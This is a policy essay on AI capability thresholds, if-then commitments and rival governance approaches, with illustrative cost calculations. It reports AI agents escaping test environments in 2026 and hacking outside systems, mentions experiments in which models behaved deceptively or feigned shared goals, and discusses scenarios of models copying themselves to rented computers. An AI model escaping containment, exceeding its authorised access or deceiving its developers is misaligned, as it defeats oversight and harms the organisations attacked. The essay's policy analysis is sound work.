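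The law is meant to produce evidence for later policies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes it as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government some power to check their claims. A year after the law passed, the report was still advising California on which companies to cover, how detailed their policies should be and how to sort through incident reports. It also called for better independent testing and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. These measures help officials notice when a model crosses a threshold, but they don't specify what officials should do next.

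The European Commission's new powers over developers make the EU's compute threshold more enforceable. A series of incidents was the first big test of those powers.

### The summer of 2026

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked into other organisations' systems. The Carnegie report describes models that found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Researchers had warned of such behaviour for years, but mostly as a hypothetical risk.

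The existing thresholds did not fit these incidents well. The incidents fell far short of SB 53's figures for casualties and damage. Anthropic had removed references to cyber operations from its policy in February. Williams and Freund suggest it may have done so because it thought such operations were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It had added a category for sabotage by AI systems, which fits the incidents better. OpenAI did have a cybersecurity threshold, but it had designed its safeguards mainly to stop customers from misusing released models, not for unreleased models being tested.

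Politicians responded quickly. Within days of OpenAI's incident in July, members of Congress introduced the shutdown bill described earlier, and California's review of emergency powers followed in the autumn. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, so Europe may not have had the power to respond to the model that escaped.

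On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories left open the possibility of making it law (webindia123, 2026, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*).

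Opinions of the accord depended largely on what people thought of self-regulation. Vice President Vance welcomed it as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and having companies police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the joint framework a positive step in many ways but thought it left questions unanswered.

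On 3 December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are dates rather than capability levels, so nobody can dispute whether one has been reached, but they won't come sooner if AI advances faster than expected. In early December, it was too early to judge whether the companies would comply.

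### Did thresholds or events move policy?

The thresholds clearly influenced companies. When their tests became inconclusive, Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards and OpenAI adopted similar ones, which were roughly what their policies called for. No disaster involving a biological weapon had happened that could explain these decisions instead. In government, compute thresholds determined which developers had to file reports and whom the European Commission could investigate.

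Events did more to determine when politicians acted. The shutdown bill and California's review both followed AI agents breaking through security, and the timing of the European inquiries suggests that events prompted them too. Public alarm put the subject on the agenda, but by early December these events had led to bills, recommendations, questions and a voluntary agreement, and no new law gave any government the power to stop a dangerous model.

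It is hard to conclude more than this without knowing what would have happened without the thresholds. Anthropic worried about biological weapons before it had a policy, and might have built its classifiers anyway. OpenAI might have been copying a competitor, responding to the same test results, or both. Crossed thresholds and incidents also have a common cause, because a model that is better at hacking will both score higher on tests and be involved in more incidents. If nobody has used Opus 4 to make a weapon, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody capable of getting past them may have tried.

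The same problem affects an argument among people who want stricter AI policy. Some think if-then commitments diverted talented people from proposals that would slow AI down directly, such as legal liability or a moratorium on data centres. Others reply that attempts to slow AI down have made even less progress, while testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards have shaped both company behaviour and laws like SB 53. Each side is comparing what happened with what would have happened if advocates had spent their time differently, which nobody can observe.

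The biggest gap in the evidence is that no government has yet tied a fixed response to a capability threshold in law. The cases here involve companies' promises, which the companies could rewrite, and compute thresholds, which mostly led to paperwork. They show how voluntary commitments tend to weaken, but they provide little direct evidence of how a statute that applied equally to every developer would work.

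### Different thresholds and uncoordinated responses

Companies' promises also depend on one another. Anthropic's earlier policy allowed it to weaken safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them, and Painter noted in 2025 that other companies had similar exceptions. Suppose, for illustration, that two companies reach a dangerous threshold. Compared with carrying on, each gains 5 if both pause, but a company that pauses alone loses 10. A company that puts the chance of the other pausing at *p* should pause only if 5*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above two-thirds. If each company thinks the chance is 50%, both will carry on, even though both would prefer to pause together.

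Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that this kind of uncertainty is built into the current system. Anthropic has its safety levels, OpenAI has "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels". Each company decides for itself when it has reached a threshold and how to respond. Their policies cover prevention in some detail but contain little about working with others if prevention fails. They also handle each type of danger separately, so none has a clear plan for a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory, or for a model that escapes but can't improve itself.

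Mengesha draws on experiments in which players must jointly contribute enough money to avoid a simulated climate disaster. When they don't know exactly where the danger begins, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed. Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" looks much like this situation, though companies, unlike most players in simple experiments, can talk to each other and face regulators.

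Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans, run by a public authority. An independent panel would write crisis scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating the threshold at which they would act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts, and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

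For a model that copies itself to rented computers, for instance, the registry might show that the developer is counting on the cloud company to close the account, while the cloud company plans to wait for a police request. It is much better to discover this in a filing than during an incident. The plans would also show a company whether its competitors intend to stop at a similar point, which could raise *p* in the example above.

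To discourage empty promises, companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own thresholds were met. Good plans could earn easier access to government contracts or public computing power. But the bonds would work only for precise promises. It would have been hard to make Anthropic forfeit a bond in November 2026 for failing to "evaluate the implications" of its threshold, and in 2025 nobody could prove whether Opus 4 had reached the weapons threshold. Mengesha acknowledges that companies prefer vague policies because they allow more flexibility. A registry that let companies choose their own thresholds might therefore fill up with vague ones, unless the authority could reject a plan.

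Detailed plans could also help attackers, so Mengesha would restrict access to them but publish the scenarios. The proposal has not been tried, but a small trial would require few resources. The six companies that signed the White House accord could each file a plan for one scenario, such as an agent escaping from a test, and find out how well the plans fit together.

### Thresholds imagined in 2020

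Some critics think the most important thresholds were crossed long ago, before anyone had written them down. They say a sensible if-then commitment made in 2020 might have required a pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done both, at least in experiments. The critics conclude that companies should honour these "retroactive if-then commitments" by pausing until safety researchers agree on which precautions are needed and the companies have adopted them.

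The argument identifies a real danger, which is that people get used to each new capability. A result that would have alarmed them a few years earlier gets only a paragraph in a technical report. Supporters also point out that precautions should apply when a model looks potentially dangerous, before there is proof. Anthropic and OpenAI took this approach to biological weapons risk in 2025.

But someone choosing a 2020 threshold in 2026 already knows which ones models have crossed, and people easily remember the warnings that came true and forget the rest. A fairer test would be to collect predictions and proposals published at the time, including thresholds that models have not reached, and calculate what share of them called for a pause. Many people in 2020 might also have expected a model capable of deception to be much more dangerous than today's models are. A well-designed commitment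 would have allowed for that by including a review after the first alarm.

Anthropic's 2023 policy is stronger evidence for the same complaint, because the company put in writing when it would pause and later removed the promise. Critics can cite the dated text instead of guessing what anyone would have written.

The proposed pause would last until safety researchers agree on the right precautions, which is not a workable condition for ending it, whichever thresholds people choose. Researchers still disagree about how much a model's deception in an artificial test reveals about its behaviour elsewhere. A company or government would also need to know whose agreement counted and what evidence would be enough to resume.

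## The argument for committing in advance, premise by premise

The argument for choosing responses before anyone needs them has five premises:

1. The warning before a serious danger may be shorter than the time a government needs to agree on a response.
2. The government can describe the conditions that matter beforehand.
3. Someone can measure those conditions honestly.
4. A response chosen now will still be roughly right when the time comes.
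5. The government will keep its commitment under pressure.

If all five premises hold for a particular danger, the government should choose its response now and tie it to a threshold. The premises may hold for one danger and fail for another, so someone could accept committing in advance on AI-assisted biological weapons but reject it on job losses. Supporters of the rival approaches doubt different premises.

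### How much warning there will be

Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. They also describe how badly institutions can misjudge rapid growth, as when the International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that solar power's growth would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year.

Forecasts of AI are unstable too. Sarma and colleagues report that in the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey held a year earlier. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years. A government can't count on a decade of warning when the experts' median estimate moved by more than that in a year.

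But a new capability doesn't change society overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. AI may find new drugs faster, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. They want to use the time to reform institutions and build many kinds of defence. They think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

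Resilience has a big advantage over thresholds because it doesn't require anyone to predict or detect a particular danger. A hospital that can keep working through a cyberattack is safer whether or not the attacker's AI model had crossed a threshold, and whichever country the model came from. This matters even more if powerful models remain widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI research automation is as close as some forecasts suggest. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. That result is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which concerned well-specified tasks. They plan to repeat their test regularly to get early warning if the result changes.

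In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that resilience will not be enough. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may be much easier to use than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may for a while have better AI, which can find weaknesses that no one has fixed yet.

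The bottlenecks that slow hospitals and employers do little to slow criminals, who don't need a regulator's approval or a retrained workforce. The first premise is therefore strong for cyberattacks, weapons and escaped models, and weaker for economic change. Resilience is worth funding in either case, and it also takes years to build. People who favor resilience can also support thresholds, as Bommasani did when he co-wrote the 2024 call for a blueprint matching conditions to policy responses.

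Some libertarians go further and would mostly wait for actual harms. Regulators who wait know what they are regulating and are less likely to block something useful out of fear. The libertarians' best example is nuclear power. Winter and Bullock, who don't share their conclusion, accept that regulation made nuclear energy too expensive to compete and that hundreds of thousands of people probably died early from air pollution as a result. Waiting works when the first harm is small enough to learn from, but Winter and Bullock reply that almost nobody would apply this policy to the private ownership of nuclear weapons.

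### Describing the conditions

Sarma and colleagues doubt that governments can specify the important thresholds in advance, partly because AI's abilities are uneven. A system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be very close to human-level AI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% involve.

Descriptions can also go out of date quickly. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind DeepSeek-R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. Winter and Bullock conclude that the bill's definition would have been more or less obsolete by January 2025. The $6 million excludes earlier experiments and the later training that turned the base model into R1, but the total could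 still have been well below the threshold.

Sarma and colleagues offer their own conditions as triggers for reassessment. One is AI completing several-week software projects without human help, and another is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners who had assumed slow progress would have to reconsider. These conditions are about as precise as many that might be used to trigger an automatic response. The larger disagreement is over what should happen once a condition is met.

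In favour of a review, Sarma and colleagues point out that the harms of a premature rule are easy to overlook. Compliance is easier for large companies than for start-ups. Restrictions on open models can concentrate power in a few companies, and badly written rules can hold back tools that defenders need. Nobody can measure how much research a rule prevented. If officials only have to show that a rule might help prevent a catastrophe, they can justify almost any rule. A review would let them ask whether a capability seen in a test gives attackers a real advantage, given everything else an attack requires.

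A review can also end with officials doing nothing, as happened repeatedly with Medicare's funding warnings. So supporters of precommitment can concede that many conditions are too vague for an automatic trigger and still want one for a narrow ability that can be described without defining human-level AI, such as coaching a novice through making a known biological weapon.

They also have to accept that the tree will miss some dangers, like the escapes of summer 2026, which didn't fit the existing thresholds well. A missing branch leaves the government roughly where it would have been without a tree. It does extra damage only if officials assume a model is safe because it hasn't crossed any threshold.

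### Measuring them honestly

People who want an early halt to AI development put most weight on the third premise. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit mainly concerned with AI causing human extinction. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will develop dangerous capabilities, so a government that waits for a test result may act too late.

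*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies this problem in a company's safety policy. Under the policy, the company would stop development only after a model had passed the critical threshold. By then, a critically dangerous model would already exist, possibly without adequate safeguards.

Advocates of an early halt also object that a threshold permits development up to that point. If a law requires companies to stop at a certain capability, competition gives each of them a reason to get as close to it as possible. That would be tolerable if tests measured the capability accurately, but with a poor test a company might pass the threshold without knowing.

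Scher and colleagues instead propose a worldwide agreement, led by the United States and China, to stop well short of the danger. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so some models that existed in 2025 had already exceeded the proposed limit. The agreement would also restrict research on AI algorithms, because better algorithms would let smaller training runs reach the same capability.

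Proponents of a halt give several reasons to act before a dangerous model exists. Once one exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. AI chips will also be in more places by then, and states may have built secret data centres. The halt could last decades, and might end once researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend).

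Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Such surveys show that the worry is common among experts, but they can't establish that 10% is the right figure.

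Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan has serious drawbacks: the world would lose some of AI's benefits, governments could abuse the monitoring, and some scientists would have to stop their research. Winter and Bullock add that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger if authoritarian states carried on. The proposed agreement tries to address this by including China from the start, but neither China nor the United States was ready to sign it when Scher and colleagues wrote.

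For this reason, MIRI's main request in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) was more modest. It asked governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt AI development if they later decided to. Along these lines, Marsh suggests in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that the United States start a registry of AI chips and develop a way to refit data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. Marsh warns that every delay makes a deal harder to verify, because there are more chips to find.

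This is a good argument for working on verification now, even for people who don't want a halt. Some options disappear if nobody works to keep them open, and a government that reached its threshold in 2029 might no longer be able to carry out its planned response.

The tests are still a problem, because Anthropic could not show whether the risk of its models helping with biological weapons was low or high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and says it was a mistake to expect a single threshold to come both early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough to win support for global action.

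The grey zone weakens the third premise, but precommitment could also help most there. A law can put the burden of proof on the developer before anyone knows which company will be affected, though doing so will restrict a larger number of harmless models.

### Choosing the response now

Winter and Bullock object mainly to the fourth premise. Their alternative, which they call radical optionality, assumes that AI could cause a change as great as the industrial revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what its benefits and risks will be or how best to manage them. It also assumes that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that governments need years to build the ability to provide it.

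From these assumptions, they conclude that governments should prepare to regulate without yet deciding how. They propose requiring companies to report safety information, protecting whistleblowers, paying for independent testing, improving security at AI companies and making it easier for governments to hire experts. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the burden on innovation would be very small. Given the stakes, they think such measures would be worth funding even if there were a 95% chance that the money would be wasted.

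Bullock argues that both sides of the AI debate should prefer this approach to the status quo. People who want strict rules would get a government that could enforce them. Companies would get some protection against clumsy regulation if the public suddenly demanded action. A libertarian might still worry that officials with new powers would find reasons to use them, and Bullock concedes that nobody can rule this out.

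Winter and Bullock are wary of fixing responses early because governments have been very bad at predicting technology and find it hard to change course once they have built a system of rules. But they also list if-then commitments among the flexible tools governments could use, so they are closer to supporting precommitment than their wariness suggests.

The two approaches differ most over delay. A government has to become able to act and then agree to act. Radical optionality speeds up the first step by having inspectors, information and legal powers ready. It does much less for the second, since expert staff can't settle whether the country should block a product worth billions of dollars. Winter and Bullock also chose not to recommend a large expansion of emergency powers, after the US Department of War apparently misused existing ones against Anthropic in a contract dispute. That caution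 is understandable, but it could leave the government without a quick way to stop an escaped model.

Anthropic's experience offers some evidence on how well responses age. Karnofsky thinks the company's 2023 plan had mixed results:

- **Stopping misuse:** The plan led Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have managed this otherwise, because it required many departments with other priorities to work together.
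- **Preventing theft:** The company strengthened its security, but the focus on protecting model weights may have drawn attention away from many smaller improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.
- **Keeping out state hackers:** With no plausible way to meet this later requirement in time, short of a long pause or slowdown, staff could either attempt long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement didn't apply soon.

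Karnofsky helped design both the original approach and its replacement, so this evaluation isn't independent. Still, the plan worked best for the nearest and most specific danger. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has since stopped specifying safeguards more than one capability level ahead. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also expects thresholds and safeguards to change through regular reassessment, partly because society will be adapting to AI.

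A government could follow the same pattern by committing firmly to the next response and only provisionally to later ones. The next response has to be better than what politicians would produce during a crisis, which is a much lower standard than being ideal. A prepared response could turn out badly, but so could acting now, because the government would have to choose with even less information.

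### Keeping the commitment

Time inconsistency is the main threat to the fifth premise. Medicare's payment formula and Anthropic's promise to pause are both examples. Breaking a promise can be worse than never making one. Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in Anthropic after it dropped its promise, and would rather a company be open about what it will do than make a commitment it won't keep.

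However, even a commitment that could be broken can be useful before anyone has to carry it out. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky expected if-then commitments to help developers plan which safeguards they would need and by when. He later wrote that the commitments were supposed to work partly through embarrassment, since a company wouldn't want to miss a standard it had publicly associated with safety.

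A law would also remove one reason for a company to abandon a promise, because its domestic competitors would face the same limit, though foreign competitors would not. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The fifth premise is therefore weakest for a long pause by a single country and much stronger for measures that reduce a company's lead only slightly, such as outside testing.

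### An example with numbers

The error-cost formula given earlier shows when to act on a particular alarm. A similar calculation can compare whole policies. All the figures here are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model will arrive. Early action costs 5 and prevents all the harm, which would otherwise be 200. If the government waits for the harm to begin, its response still costs 5 but prevents only 30% of the harm, leaving 140.

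- **Acting now** costs 5 whether or not the danger is real.
- **Reacting late** has an expected cost of 0.1 × (5 + 140) = 14.5.
- **Using a trigger** requires monitoring, which costs 0.5. Suppose it detects 80% of dangers in time for the same early action and gives a false alarm in 10% of the cases where there is no danger. Real alarms then add 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.4, and false alarms add 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45. In the remaining 20% of dangerous cases the government reacts late, which adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 145 = 2.9. The total is 4.25.

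The trigger has the lowest expected loss, but only by a small margin. Most of that loss comes from missed dangers, so the result depends heavily on how good the test is. If the test detects a share *d* of dangers, the trigger's expected loss is 15.45 − 14*d*. At 60% detection the loss rises to 7.05, which is worse than acting now, and the two options tie at about 75%.

Each camp would change different inputs. The table changes one at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

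| Change | Who might argue for it | Act now | React late | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5 | 14.5 | 4.25 |
| Test detects 60% of dangers | Early-halt advocates | 5 | 14.5 | 7.05 |
| Chance of danger is 20% | Early-halt advocates | 5 | 29 | 7.5 |
| Harm is 2,000 | Early-halt advocates | 5 | 140.5 | 29.45 |
| Chance of danger is 0.5% | Libertarians | 5 | 0.73 | 1.16 |
| Action costs 20, early or late | Libertarians, Winter and Bullock | 20 | 16 | 7.1 |
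| Late reaction averts 95% of the harm | Supporters of resilience | 5 | 1.5 | 1.65 |

With the other figures unchanged, acting now has a lower expected loss than the trigger if the chance of danger is above about 12%. Reacting late has the lowest expected loss if the chance is below about 0.9%, or if late action can prevent more than about 94% of the harm. People who put the harm at 2,000 would prefer a trigger only if the test detected more than 97% of dangers.

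Radical optionality doesn't have its own column because a government can build capacity alongside any of the three policies. Suppose better preparation doubled the share of harm that late action prevents, from 30% to 60%. Reacting late would then cost 8.5 and the trigger 3.05, excluding the cost of preparation. Capacity helps both policies, but in this example it doesn't replace the trigger.

Sarma and colleagues recommend having officials review alarms, and the example can also show when this is worthwhile. A perfect review would reject every false alarm and save 0.45. But officials might fail to act in time on some real alarms, and each failure would cost 140 more than prompt action. A real alarm has an 8% chance of occurring, so the review is worthwhile only if officials act in time on at least 96% of real alarms. If the action costs 50 instead of 5, rejecting false alarms saves 4.5, and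 the review is worthwhile if officials act in time on at least about 60% of real alarms.

The fifth premise matters as much as the quality of the test. Suppose the government sometimes abandons its promise when an alarm sounds, and then reacts late if the danger is real. The trigger then beats acting now only if the government keeps its promise at least 93% of the time. Even at 50%, the trigger's expected loss is about 9.6, compared with 14.5 for having no plan. The expected loss of 5 for acting now also depends on the government sticking to its policy, and a ban with no visible danger behind it might be just as hard to maintain.

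### Disagreements about facts and about values

Researchers can measure several of the disputed inputs, including how often a test misses a known ability, how long an agency takes to respond and how quickly defenders repair software. They can't measure the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe in the same way, so disagreement about it may last until it is too late to act.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers, because the calculation adds up losses regardless of who bears them. When officials restrict a harmless model, its developer loses sales, which might put a small company out of business while a large one could wait. Customers lose too, perhaps including a patient who needed a drug the model would have helped find. When officials miss a dangerous model, the victims may include people in other countries and people who never used AI.

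Someone who thinks developers should bear the risks they create will accept more false alarms than someone thinking about the patient. A government could reduce the conflict by compensating companies for delays that turn out to be unnecessary. Taxpayers would then bear the cost, and companies would have less reason to fight the trigger. But compensation might also encourage companies to build models likely to set off an alarm, so it should probably cover only part of the loss.

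People also disagree about whether to average over outcomes at all. Scher and colleagues treat a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, and many people would agree even if the expected benefits were enormous. Winter and Bullock reply that AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so there could be catastrophic risks on both sides. Whether AI would do so is a factual question, but how much certain progress to give up to guard against a small chance of losing everything is a question of values.

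When the facts are too uncertain for calculation, people fall back on a default assumption. Supporters of a strict precautionary principle presume that a new technology is dangerous until someone proves it safe. Winter and Bullock prefer to presume that it will be beneficial, because most technologies have been in the long run. That record is good evidence about ordinary technologies but weaker evidence about one that could cause human extinction, since nobody would have survived to record a failure.

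### Which responses to make automatic

The calculation about reviews suggests using automatic triggers, rather than reassessment triggers, for responses that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, because a false alarm would do little damage and a slow review could do a lot. Crossing a threshold could automatically require a developer to share its test results, admit outside examiners, tighten its security and briefly delay a model's release.

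More drastic responses, such as suspending training across the industry or withdrawing a widely used product, require more judgement. For these, crossing the threshold should require a named official to make a decision within a fixed time. The official could then consider the circumstances that Sarma and colleagues worry about, while the deadline would make it harder to ignore the warning. But if a fast response is needed, for example because a model is copying itself to other computers, a temporary shutdown may have to begin before any review, even though it is expensive.

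This division also answers much of Winter and Bullock's objection, because the law would fix only modest responses to nearby dangers and leave later responses open. Governments should start building resilience, hiring expert staff and developing the technology to verify an international agreement now, without waiting for a threshold, because these take years to develop and are useful in many possible futures.

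Advocates of an early halt would find this design inadequate because it would let companies keep developing more powerful AI and relies on tests that might miss the most dangerous model. The government could partly address their concerns by setting thresholds far below the suspected danger and requiring developers to prove that a model is safe when the tests are unclear. But someone who thinks no available test could give enough warning of an AI that humans can't control would still see a choice between stopping now and accepting the risk, wherever the thresholds were set.

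Libertarians would object to the automatic part for the opposite reason, because even a short delay gives officials power over a product that may be harmless. An expiry date and prompt access to a court would limit that power, but they wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks the danger is negligible. If the danger is negligible, waiting is also the better choice in the example.
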